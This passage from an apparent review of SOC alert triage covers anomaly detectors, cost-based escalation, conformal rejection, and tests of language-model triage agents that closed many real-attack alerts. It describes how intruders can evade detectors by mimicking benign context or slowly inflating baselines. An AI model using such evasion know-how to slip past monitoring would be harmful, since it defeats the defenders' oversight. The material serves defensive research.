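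Teuwen and colleagues also compared DeepCASE's attention weights with an expert's judgement of which earlier events mattered. On the unfiltered data, about 30% of the weightings had little in common with the expert's. But a second expert agreed with the first only about as well as DeepCASE did, so the disagreement is weak evidence against the weights.

### Following the chain of causes

DeepCASE uses the order of events on a machine but has no information about which event caused which. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses operating-system logs to reconstruct the causes. In one of its examples, a receptionist looking for a PDF reader downloads ransomware, which starts connecting to other computers in the company. When the receptionist's computer slows down, a technician runs a diagnostic script on it, which sends its report to another machine. Both connections raise alerts that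 look much the same. But the chain of events behind the first starts with a download from an unfamiliar website and ends with a program encrypting files, while the chain behind the second consists of routine maintenance commands.

NoDoze traces each alert back to its causes and forward to its effects, and scores every path through the resulting graph. For each step, it calculates

*M* = (times this source did this to this target) / (times this source did this to any target).

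If a word processor has started 1,000 programs across the company and two of them were command shells, *M* is 0.002 for starting a shell. NoDoze multiplies *M* by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the source and one for the target. For a process, these factors depend on how many days passed without a new link to or from it. For a file, they depend on its type, and programs get a low value because attackers often use them. The anomaly score of a path is

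1 − (product of these values over all steps).

NoDoze ranks paths much as it would by adding up the rarities of their steps, since taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum. A single very rare step is enough for a high score, but so is a long path of ordinary steps, because ten steps with a value of 0.8 each multiply to only 0.11. NoDoze corrects for this with a factor estimated from known false alarms.

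Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America. Over five days, a commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from attacks the researchers had simulated and 314 were false alarms. With the threshold set to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms. At 20 minutes per alert, that would save analysts about 90 hours.

The researchers set the threshold using the correct answers for the same alerts they tested it on, so the result does not show that NoDoze catches every attack. Attacks were also unusually common in the test, at one alert in seven. In the Illinois data, where one alert in 10,000 was real, a filter that kept 16% of the harmless alerts would leave about 1,600 of them for every real one. NoDoze might still put the real alert near the top of those 1,600, but such a small test cannot show that.

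The method also assumes that the detector has raised an alert for every attack and that each attack involves at least one unusual step. Hassan and colleagues exclude intruders who imitate normal behaviour. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, systems such as DeepCASE and NoDoze can perform worse when attackers use new methods or when harmless activity resembles an attack.

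### Why unusual does not mean malicious

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 first-time events a day, such as a user's first login to a server, and one of them is part of an attack. Analysts have time to read 50. They cannot use newness to choose which ones because all 1,000 events are equally new. If they pick at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing the attack.

Suppose that 900 of these events come from a new backup program. An analyst recognises it as harmless, and the system stops showing its events. The analysts can then read 50 of the remaining 100, and their chance of seeing the attack rises to 50%. The improvement comes from the analyst's knowledge of one fact about the organisation that was not available to the detector. The detector itself is no better at finding unusual events than before.

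Tests with real SOC data are uncommon in this field. Ndichu and colleagues found production or field evidence in only a small part of the 87 core studies in their survey. A recent exception is *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), by Ghifiardi and Rachman. They used alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, all of which analysts had labelled as threats or harmless. They trained an isolation forest and an autoencoder on older data, then tested both on 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days.

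The models used seven features, including the time of day, whether the alert named a source machine, and the category the SIEM had assigned. The table shows how often each method would rank a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless alert; guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | All seven features | Without the SIEM's category |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.407 |
| Autoencoder | 0.715 | 0.432 |

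Without the SIEM's category, both methods did worse than guessing, which means threats tended to look more ordinary than harmless alerts. The category alone scored 0.995, but it was much less useful when combined with six other features in an anomaly detector. The category's high score may be partly circular. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that the SIEM's rules may reflect analysts' earlier verdicts, and the analysts may also have followed the SIEM's category when they labelled the alerts.

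The two methods also ranked different alerts as most unusual. The alerts had only 503 distinct combinations of features, and the researchers compared the 32 combinations that each method ranked highest. The two lists shared no combinations, whereas two random lists would share about two. Nearly all the alerts on both lists were threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman see this as a reason to use several methods together, since each finds threats that the others rank lower. It also means that which alerts count as most unusual depends heavily on the choice of method.

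The researchers then applied the trained models to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. About 61% of the alerts the isolation forest selected were threats, as were 63% of those the autoencoder selected, but random selection would have given 66%. The agency's SIEM recorded different information, so the researchers had to substitute some features, such as using severity in place of category. The failure therefore shows that such a model may not transfer to another organisation's records, but one trained on the agency's own data might have worked. There is also reason for caution because about half of the company's alerts counted as threats, far more than in Illinois, so the label must cover much more than successful attacks.

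### Learning from analysts' answers

In the backup example, the analyst's answer was more useful than a better score would have been. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for an isolation forest to learn from such answers. The analyst says whether a highly ranked case is of interest, and the program then ranks the other cases again.

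Each tree in an isolation forest divides past activity into regions, and an ordinary forest gives every region the same weight. With feedback, the score becomes

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … ,

where *z* is what a region contributes to the case's score and *w* is that region's weight. If the analyst answers that a case is harmless, the program lowers the weights of the regions that made it score highly. Other cases in those regions then move down too. If the case is an attack, the weights go up and similar cases rise.

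In the example, one answer about the backup program could push down the other 899 events from the same source, moving the attack from about position 500 on average to about position 50. Das, Wong and colleagues report that feedback significantly improved the isolation forest's performance. How much earlier a real attack would appear depends on whether the harmless cases resemble each other more than they resemble the attack. If a SOC's false alarms have hundreds of unrelated causes, each answer removes only a few alarms.

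The program must also choose which case to ask about. Das, Islam and colleagues (2019) always ask about the highest-scoring case, and in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* they explain why this simple strategy works well with tree-based detectors. It suits a SOC because the analyst would read that case next anyway. However, the program gets no answers about cases it ranks low, so it has little chance of correcting a low score for an attack. Some researchers use conformal prediction, a method for controlling error rates, to address the separate problem of when a system should ask a person.

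Amran Siddiqui, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later developed a simpler method with other researchers called feedback-guided anomaly discovery. It adjusts the weights a little after each of the analyst's answers, without solving the whole problem again.

Analysts can give reliable answers only if they can see why a case stands out. A sequential feature explanation, which Siddiqui also worked on, shows the features of a case one at a time, starting with the most informative, until the analyst has seen enough to decide. Suppose an employee logs in to the payroll server from home at 3 a.m. Of their last 1,000 logins, 200 were from home, 100 were at night and 80 were to the payroll server.

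The explanation starts with the payroll server, the rarest of the three features. It then adds the feature that makes the combination rarest. Thirty of the 80 payroll logins were from home, but none were at night, so the hour comes next. The analyst now knows that this person has never used the payroll server at night, and may not need to see the third feature. Researchers can compare explanations by how many features people need before they recognise a case as anomalous, and fewer is better. The explanation covers only why the login is rare, so the analyst still has to find out whether the employee was working late on the payroll.

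### When an attack becomes normal

Feedback raised the chance of seeing the attack from 5% to 50%, assuming the attack was not among the 900 events the system removed. If the probability that the system removed it is *q*, the chance becomes (1 − *q*) × 50%. That is still better than 5% as long as *q* is below 90%, so on any one day the feedback is almost certainly worthwhile.

Suppose an intruder causes one new event every day for two weeks. Analysts who read a random 50 of each day's 1,000 events have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one of the intruder's events. If the system has learned to drop events of that kind, the chance stays at zero for as long as the intruder remains.

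An analyst's mistake is the most direct way for an attack to enter a system's record of normal behaviour. ANCHOR, a system in which language models investigate possible attacks, can add false alarms to its record, according to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026). If an analyst wrongly calls part of an attack a false alarm, similar activity by the same intruder may then match that record.

In DeepCASE, the analyst can make such a mistake without misjudging any case. If ten of the 1,000 cases in a cluster are malicious, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 90% of the time. The analyst will then correctly judge all ten sampled cases to be harmless, and DeepCASE will close everything that matches the cluster. Van Ede and colleagues found that 238 of their 1,642 clusters contained more than one risk level. With ten samples, an analyst would give such a cluster the right label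 about 85% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 95 samples, and 99% would take 262.

Attackers can also try to disguise an event by changing its context. Van Ede and colleagues simulated this by inserting random events before risky ones. DeepCASE sent 20% of the risky events to a person when nothing was inserted, 36% when half of the context was random, and 98% when all of it was. Random insertions therefore made attacks more visible. An attacker who knew the clusters could do better by copying the context of a harmless one. This could work for the 6.3% of clusters whose event also occurred in a harmless cluster.

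An intruder can gradually change what a detector treats as usual, without inside knowledge or a mistake by an analyst. Imagine a detector that raises an alert when a machine uploads more than twice its usual daily amount. Each evening, the detector updates the usual amount by adding 90% of the old figure to 10% of that day's uploads. An intruder who uploads one and a half times the current usual amount every day never raises an alert, and the usual amount grows by 5% a day. After 60 days, it is almost 19 times the original amount.

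An intruder can similarly make an event look common by repeating it. An event that happened once in 10,000 comparable events has a rarity of about 13. If an intruder repeats it 100 times, its rarity falls to below 7. To limit such manipulation, NoDoze counts the same event only once per machine per day. An intruder can still raise the count by repeating the event daily or on many machines.

A SOC cannot just stop updating its system, because legitimate activity changes too. Van Ede and colleagues found that DeepCASE could match 94% of events to known clusters when they updated it daily, but 87% when they did not update it. Das, Islam and colleagues' method detects when new data have drifted from the old and then adapts the model, but the change alone is not enough to determine whether a new backup program or an intruder caused it.

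One safeguard is to keep an old baseline alongside the recent one and compare new activity with both. In the upload example, the traffic on day 60 is only one and a half times the recent average, but 28 times the average from two months earlier. Legitimate growth would also stand out in this comparison, so someone would have to check where the extra data went.

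## When should a system ask a person instead of closing an alert?

Checking where the extra data went takes an analyst's time. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, how much work the check takes and how much harm a missed attack would do.

### What a review is worth

Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns an attack, *R* the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a missed attack. Closing the alert costs *pM* on average. Escalating it costs *R*, if the analyst always recognises an attack. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

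*p* > *R*/*M*.

If a review costs 20 dollars (*R*) and a missed attack costs 20,000 dollars (*M*), the system should send an alert to an analyst when the probability of an attack is above *R*/*M*, or 0.1%. An alert that is 99.8% likely to be harmless should still go to an analyst, because it has a 0.2% chance of being an attack. If analysts recognise only a share *d* of the attacks they review, the threshold rises to *R*/(*dM*), which is 0.125% when *d* is 80%.

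The policy depends on the cost of a missed attack, which is hard to estimate. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report's average of 4.88 million dollars per data breach. With that figure as *M*, the threshold falls to about one in 244,000. In Illinois about one alert in 10,000 concerned a successful attack, so even an average alert would be worth reviewing, and reviewing every alert would cost about 500,000 dollars a day. With *M* at 20,000 dollars, reviewing an average Illinois alert would cost ten times what it saved.

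The breach figure is probably too high for a single alert, since an attack often raises several alerts and a later one may still reveal it. *M* should be the extra loss expected from closing this alert. That loss is larger for a payroll server than for a test machine, so using one threshold for all alerts is a simplification.

### Probabilities near one in a thousand

The rule assumes that one in a thousand alerts with a stated attack probability of 0.1% involves an attack. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and many models lack it.

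A common reason is that the training data contained too many attacks. Suppose half of the training cases were attacks, but only one in 1,000 alerts in the SOC is. The odds of an attack are about 1,000 times lower than the model learned. A stated probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, therefore corresponds to about 0.9%, and a stated 50% corresponds to 0.1%, the threshold in the example. This correction works only if attacks look the same in the training data as in the SOC, and harmless alerts do too.

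Engineers can also calibrate a model by running it on separate labelled cases and learning how its scores translate into frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Both need enough labelled cases near the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 alerts in some score range are attacks, analysts would have to label about 3,000 of them and find no attacks. At 20 dollars each, that costs 60,000 dollars. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labelled alerts, because the sample must include about 96 attacks.

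A SOC can limit the share of real attacks its filter may suppress instead of estimating the harm from missed attacks. Ndichu and colleagues report that production systems typically allow less than 2% of real attacks to be suppressed. But this limit is also hard to verify. To show that its miss rate is below 2%, a filter would have to face about 150 unrelated attacks without suppressing any, and the Illinois SOC recorded three successful attacks in 20 months.

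In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the cost rule to the confidence that a system displays to analysts. They assumed a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Their threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.09%. This is slightly below *R*/*M* because they count a review as a cost only if the alert was harmless. They trained two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, and compared three rules for escalating alerts.

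| Classifier | Escalate when | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score is at least 9.09% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score is at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
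| Random forest | Raw score is at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score is at least 9.09% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as three analyst interfaces, but they simulated the users. The 70% rule represents analysts who see uncalibrated confidence scores and escalate only when the score is high. The researchers planned a study with 40 people but left it for later. The results therefore confirm that a low threshold works better when misses do serious harm, but they are not evidence that a different display changes what analysts do.

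The third rule also changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the effect of calibration alone is unknown. Its safeguard escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, but this never changes a decision because those scores are already above the 9.09% threshold for escalation.

### A fixed number of reviews a day

The cost rule might select 20 alerts one day and 500 the next, but the analysts can review only 50 a day. On a busy day, the system should rank alerts by *pM*, the expected loss that a review could prevent, and escalate the top 50. An alert with a 0.2% chance of being an attack on a laptop, where a miss would cost 20,000 dollars, has a *pM* of 40 dollars. An alert with a 0.05% chance of being an attack on a payroll server, where a miss would cost 1 million dollars, has a *pM* of 500 dollars and should rank higher.

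Poor calibration doesn't always change the ranking, since alerts stay in the same order if every probability is ten times too high. But if only the phishing detector's probabilities are too high, phishing alerts displace better candidates from the top 50.

A limit on reviews also raises the value an alert must have to merit one. If the SOC can review only fifty alerts and the fiftieth most valuable is worth 200 dollars, it will leave an alert worth 100 dollars unread, even though a review costs only 20. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a related effect, in which the cost of passing a case to a person depends on how busy the experts already are. The same case may therefore merit a review when analysts are free but not during a backlog.

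Ndichu and colleagues list studies of how to select alerts when analysts' capacity is limited, and several of these used only simulations. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) adds experts' priority labels to real incident queues. Its scoring method comes from text search, where a word counts for more if it is rare across all documents. The score is a simple sum, so an analyst can see which parts of an incident contributed to it.

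A predictable cut-off helps an attacker who can keep an alert just below it. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats prioritisation as a game against an attacker who knows the state of the system. The defender chooses alerts partly at random, so the attacker cannot be sure that a low-ranked alert will go unread.

### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A system can be unsure about an alert because the case is ambiguous or because it is novel. An ambiguous case resembles both attacks and harmless activity. For example, support staff and intruders both use remote-control software, so an alert about a new installation could point to either one. A novel case resembles neither, as when a machine starts using a protocol that has never appeared on the network.

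An analyst can often settle an ambiguous case by checking one more fact, such as whether the help desk installed the software. A novel case may need a specialist because nobody yet knows which fact would settle it.

A single probability can hide the difference between an ambiguous case and a novel one. A classifier with two labels must divide 100% between them, even if the case resembles nothing in its training data. It may give a novel case a 50% probability of being malicious, as it would an ambiguous one, or 0.01% if the case happens to lie far from the boundary on the harmless side. An anomaly score would flag the novel case but not the ambiguous one.

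Conformal prediction can separate the two because it tests each label on its own. The class-wise version needs a set of past attacks and a set of harmless cases that were not used for training. A nonconformity score measures how badly a case fits a label, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label. For each label, the system then calculates a p-value:

*p*-value = (1 + number of past cases with that label that fit the label no better than the new case does) / (1 + number of past cases with that label).

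Suppose a system compares a new alert with 99 past harmless alerts and 99 past attacks. If 39 of the harmless alerts fit the benign label no better than the new alert does, the benign p-value is (39 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.40. If 34 of the attacks fit the malicious label no better than the new alert does, the malicious p-value is 0.35. At a 5% level, the system keeps every label with a p-value above 0.05, so it keeps both labels here.

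| Benign p-value | Malicious p-value | Labels kept | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01 | Benign | May close the alert |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | Malicious | Escalates a probable attack |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Both | Escalates an ambiguous case |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Neither | Escalates a novel case |

The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of attacks lose the malicious label, whatever model produced the scores. The system never closes an alert that keeps this label, so on average it closes at most 5% of attacks. The guarantee does not cover individual alerts, so it does not give the probability that a particular closed alert was harmless.

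It also requires enough past attacks. With *n* of them, the lowest possible malicious p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). If a SOC had three past attacks, the p-value could never fall below 0.25, so the malicious label would always remain and the system could not close any alerts. The system needs at least 19 past attacks to close alerts at a 5% level, and at least 999 at a 0.1% level.

Testing each class separately matters because attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, a system could keep the right label for 95% of all alerts while dropping it for every attack. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) found a milder form of this problem in language models trained to classify network traffic. With one threshold for all classes, the models kept the right label for about 95% of cases overall but only 48% in the worst class.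 Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst-class figure to 98%.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new and past cases are exchangeable, which means any order of them would have been equally likely. A software update can break this assumption by making harmless alerts look different from last month's. Attackers also break it when they change their behaviour to avoid detection.

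Li tested the second problem by randomly changing traffic features that an attacker can control, such as packet counts. The system was supposed to keep the right label 95% of the time. On three public datasets, the rate fell to about 84%, 37% and 9%. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of changes restored it to about 95%. But on the dataset where the rate had fallen to 37%, the system then kept more than four of the five possible labels on average, so it hardly ever reached a decision and would have sent nearly every case to an analyst.

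This repair also depends on knowing how the attacker will change the traffic. When a simulated attacker could query the model and choose the most damaging of 20 changes, the rate fell again, to 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another. Li then removed every feature the simulated attacker could change. The attack no longer had an effect, but accuracy on normal traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The five remaining features included the connection's duration and the amount of data sent back, both of which a real attacker could probably influence.

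### Rejecting unfamiliar malware

Malware researchers faced the problem of changing data earlier. Malware authors keep altering their programs, so a classifier trained on one year's samples performs worse on the next year's, a problem called concept drift. Transcend, a system published in 2017, used p-values to decide when to reject a classifier's answer and set the file aside for an expert.

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero et al., 2020) introduces Transcendent, a faster successor to Transcend. It calculates a p-value, called credibility, for the label the classifier chose, and rejects the answer if the credibility is below a threshold for that label. It can also use confidence, which is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other label. The ambiguous alert in the table has a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.65. If the classifier called the novel alert malicious, its credibility would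 be 0.02 and its confidence 0.99, so high confidence does not rule out novelty.

Barbero and colleagues trained an Android malware classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most malware and raises few false alarms. Without rejection, F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps that Transcendent did not reject, it averaged between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the variant. With rejection based on the classifier's own probabilities, it was 0.39 to 0.53.

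Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, and an earlier estimate was that an average company could manually review 80. In two of the three variants, the classifier would have missed every malicious app that Transcendent rejected. This is strong evidence that p-values can be used to find a classifier's mistakes under gradual change, at least for Android malware. A suspicious file can also be quarantined until someone reviews it, whereas an intruder stays active while an alert waits for review.

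Recent systems still use rejection but have changed how they decide what to reject. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) calculates p-values from the uncertainty of several neural networks instead of the output of one. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites Transcend and Transcendent as examples of rejection under drift, along with CADE, which also explains why a sample is new.

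*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to label a case "harmless" or "malware", or to reject it. During training, the program gets a small reward for rejecting a case it would have got wrong and a much larger penalty for rejecting one it would have got right. The program beat the best comparison system in 11 of 12 tests, by an average of 19 points on a 100-point scale based on F1. The largest gains came with a small set of features that the comparison systems handled very badly.

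The workload was hard to predict. On the same collection of apps, the program rejected between 45 and 80 a month with one set of features and between 556 and 655 with the other. Raising the penalty for rejection sometimes had almost no effect, so a SOC could not rely on it to keep reviews within its capacity.

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Transcendent's methods to network intrusion detection. Its system retrains itself when low p-values suggest that traffic has changed. The results were nearly perfect on ten household devices, but most of the attacks flooded a device with traffic, which is easy to notice. The researchers have not yet tested quieter attacks, such as data theft, or attackers who try to fool the system.

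### Would the analyst do better?

In selective classification, a system may decline to answer. If an error has a penalty of 1 and asking a person has a penalty of *r*, Chow's rule is to ask whenever the system's most likely answer has a probability below 1 − *r*. With *r* at 0.1, the system answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

Suppose a system can also isolate a machine automatically, and isolating a harmless one costs $500. With the earlier costs, the system should close the alert if the probability of an attack is below 0.1%, isolate the machine if the probability is above 96%, and ask an analyst in between. The lower threshold is much closer to 0% than the upper one is to 100% because a missed attack costs much more than a needless isolation.

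Chow's rule assumes that every review is equally useful. Learning to defer drops this assumption by also estimating where the person is likely to be right. For example, a triage agent might be right 80% of the time on both logins from abroad and deliberately obscured scripts. An analyst who can look up travel plans might be right 95% of the time on the logins but only 60% of the time on the scripts. Chow's rule would treat both kinds of alert alike. A system that has learned to defer would send a login to the analyst and a script to a malware specialist, or decide on the script itself if no specialist is available.

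*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), a medical paper, gives a simple formula for this choice. It adds "defer" to the possible treatments and sets its value to

*r*(defer) = *r*(*a*) + λ,

where *r*(*a*) is the value of the treatment *a* that the doctor chose, and λ is a bonus that makes the system defer more often. The formula needs to know how the doctor's choice would have turned out. A SOC usually has no such record for alerts that a program closed.

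*To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses this gap with a system that learns only from the cases it passes to people. Like the anomaly detectors that learn from analysts' answers, it gets no corrections on alerts it handles itself, so it has to keep passing some alerts to people even where it seems reliable.

When to ask a person also depends on how much time analysts have. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) studies fraud alerts, where one model flags cases and a second system decides which of them to pass to experts with limited time. For security alerts, Ndichu and colleagues describe L2DHF, which learns from analysts' feedback when to defer to them. Its developers report 37% fewer deferrals and better prioritisation. However, the feedback was simulated, the accuracy measure was unusual, and the paper did not disclose which systems L2DHF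 was compared with.

A2C (automation, augmentation and collaboration) is a staged workflow that separates work a system does alone, work in which it assists an analyst, and work the two do together. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and match each to a human role and a required degree of trust. They illustrate the levels with a language-model assistant in a simulated network, which shows that such a design is workable but not that it catches more attacks.

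Checking ambiguous cases in stages can save money. If an automatic lookup costs one dollar and correctly settles half of them, it saves an average of ten dollars of review time per case. A wrong answer from the lookup could close an alert about a real attack, so some triage agents require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

### How deferral fails

All these methods send uncertain cases to an analyst, so they miss errors that the system makes with high confidence. The alert about web-02 looked just like about ninety harmless ones. A system trained on those alerts would have given it a very low probability of attack and a high benign p-value, and would have closed it.

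Better calibration does not remove this problem. Suppose 100,000 alerts look like routine maintenance, but ten of them concern attacks. A perfectly calibrated system gives each alert a 0.01% probability of concerning an attack. At the earlier costs, closing them all would cost $200,000 and reviewing them all would cost $2 million, so the cost rule closes every alert, including the ten that concern attacks. To find those ten, the SOC needs information that the score does not include.

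Many real systems are less well calibrated than that. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that a malware classifier can be accurate and still have unreliable confidence scores. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested 24 Android malware detectors. Their uncertainty estimates helped somewhat when the data changed over time, but malware altered to evade detection could make them useless.

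A system can also send too many alerts to analysts. With class-wise conformal prediction at a 5% level, about 500 of every 10,000 harmless alerts lose their benign label even if nothing has changed. If 10,000 harmless alerts arrive each day and each review takes ten minutes, analysts spend about 83 hours a day on those 500. At a 1% level, only about 100 lose the benign label, but more alerts keep both the benign and malicious labels, which makes them ambiguous. An attacker can add to this workload by triggering unusual but harmless events.

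Alahmadi and colleagues describe alarm burnout, which suggests that the extra alerts also affect how well analysts work. Suppose a cautious system sends analysts 500 alerts a day, which include 95% of attacks. If the tired analysts recognise 40% of the attacks they see, the SOC catches 38% of all attacks. A stricter system sends only 50 alerts a day, which include 70% of attacks. If analysts with more time recognise 90% of those attacks, the SOC catches 63% of the total.

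## Why do language-model agents close alerts about real attacks?

A triage agent searches the organisation's records before it closes or escalates an alert, so it can find facts that a system scoring only the alert's features would miss, such as that a maintenance script has stopped running. But in the most detailed public test, every agent built on a standard design closed at least 40% of the alerts about attacks.

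### From an alert to a written reason

A triage agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. The program gives the model the alert, instructions and a list of searches it may request. For example, the model might request all logins by one user in the hour around the alert. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next reply. In a common design called ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), these steps repeat until the model returns a verdict with a written reason or reaches a limit on searches.

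The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for a university's SOC follows the analysts' usual steps. If an alert concerns a connection to an outside address, the agent checks the address against databases of known threats and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that made the connection. It then uses network records to identify the device and its owner, and drafts a report. Each search needs a result from an earlier one, so an early mistake can misdirect the whole investigation. The agent can read records but not change them, and an analyst closes every ticket, a final check that is missing when an agent can close alerts itself.

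### How far SOCs use agents

Thurner and colleagues held their 25 interviews between January 2025 and April 2026. Practitioners mostly valued language models for writing reports, summarising threat news and turning plain-language questions into SIEM searches. They thought incident analysis would be valuable but hard to achieve, and a majority wanted models to help with triage rather than automate it. One analyst who had tried a language model for triage found it too generic for customers' systems. Another participant's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft.

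A few organisations had gone further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed a language model to handle some alerts, including "impossible traveller" alerts, which report logins to the same account from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in that time.

Participants rated over-reliance, or accepting the system's verdict when it is wrong, as the greatest risk. One manager described how people could skip a review because the model has worked well so far, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. For this reason, a majority wanted models to lean towards false positives. Only people who had used language models could take part, so the interviews cannot show what share of SOCs use them.

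Companies also sell triage agents. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) name Radiant Security and Dropzone AI, which advertise agents that carry out complete investigations. But Banstola and colleagues note that vendors publish little beyond marketing material about how their agents work.

At the university, analysts used the agent for 48% of tickets in the last four weeks of the study. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of the 108 reports the researchers examined, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Much of the disagreement came from the agent's caution. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule about network tunnels, which students often set up for their own projects.

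In all seven cases where the agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The agent therefore seems more likely than the analysts to call an alert malicious. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, so if the agent and the analyst both mistook an attack for harmless activity, the study would count that as agreement.

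### A test with known answers

To count the attacks an agent misses, researchers need alerts whose causes are known. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM. The researchers selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 concerned attacks and 1,022 were harmless. The agent receives one alert, chooses its own searches and must close the alert or escalate it. The researchers compared five common reasoning methods, each using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

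| Method | How the agent reaches its verdict | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
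| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 5,100 per alert. Chain-of-Verification missed the most attacks and used about 33,400 tokens per alert.

The evidence needed to catch most of the attacks was available. All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one method. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts.

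### What went wrong in the investigations

The researchers examined all 6,235 investigations, one for each method and alert. They found that agents usually closed an attack alert if their searches returned nothing. ReAct closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which it found no records, and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned something. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which they found no records.

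A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something in a real attack. Suppose an alert has a 50% chance of being about a real attack. If 80% of intruders would leave an outbound connection in the firewall log and harmless activity never would, finding no connection lowers the chance to 17%. If the firewall log is missing, as it was for web-02, the search finds nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the chance should stay at 50%.

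In ALERT-BENCH, searches that found nothing were no more informative than searches of a missing log. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding a single record, and 211 of these (18.4%) were about real attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an attack was no less likely when an agent found nothing. Empty searches can explain only some of the 602 wrong closures, because in 391 of them at least one search had returned records.

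The second problem was that self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In both methods, the model reviews its verdict with its earlier reasoning still in context. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding a new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had.

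Self-review made both agents less accurate, but it caused only Chain-of-Verification to miss many more attacks. The number of attacks that agent caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine mainly escalated harmless alerts, and its false positives rose from 8 to 65.

Third, the agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrong closure is harder to correct. For each method, the number of searches before closing and before escalating differed by no more than 25%. With four methods, the agents had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct agents, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned something before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This finding overlaps with the first, since agents that close alerts after finding nothing will have found less before closing.

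### AIDA: a challenge before closing

The same researchers designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these problems. It divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model, and an ordinary program that runs the searches.

1. The investigator makes up to five searches. It must then commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
2. The challenger receives the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for claims the evidence does not support, evidence against the verdict, and missing information that could change it.
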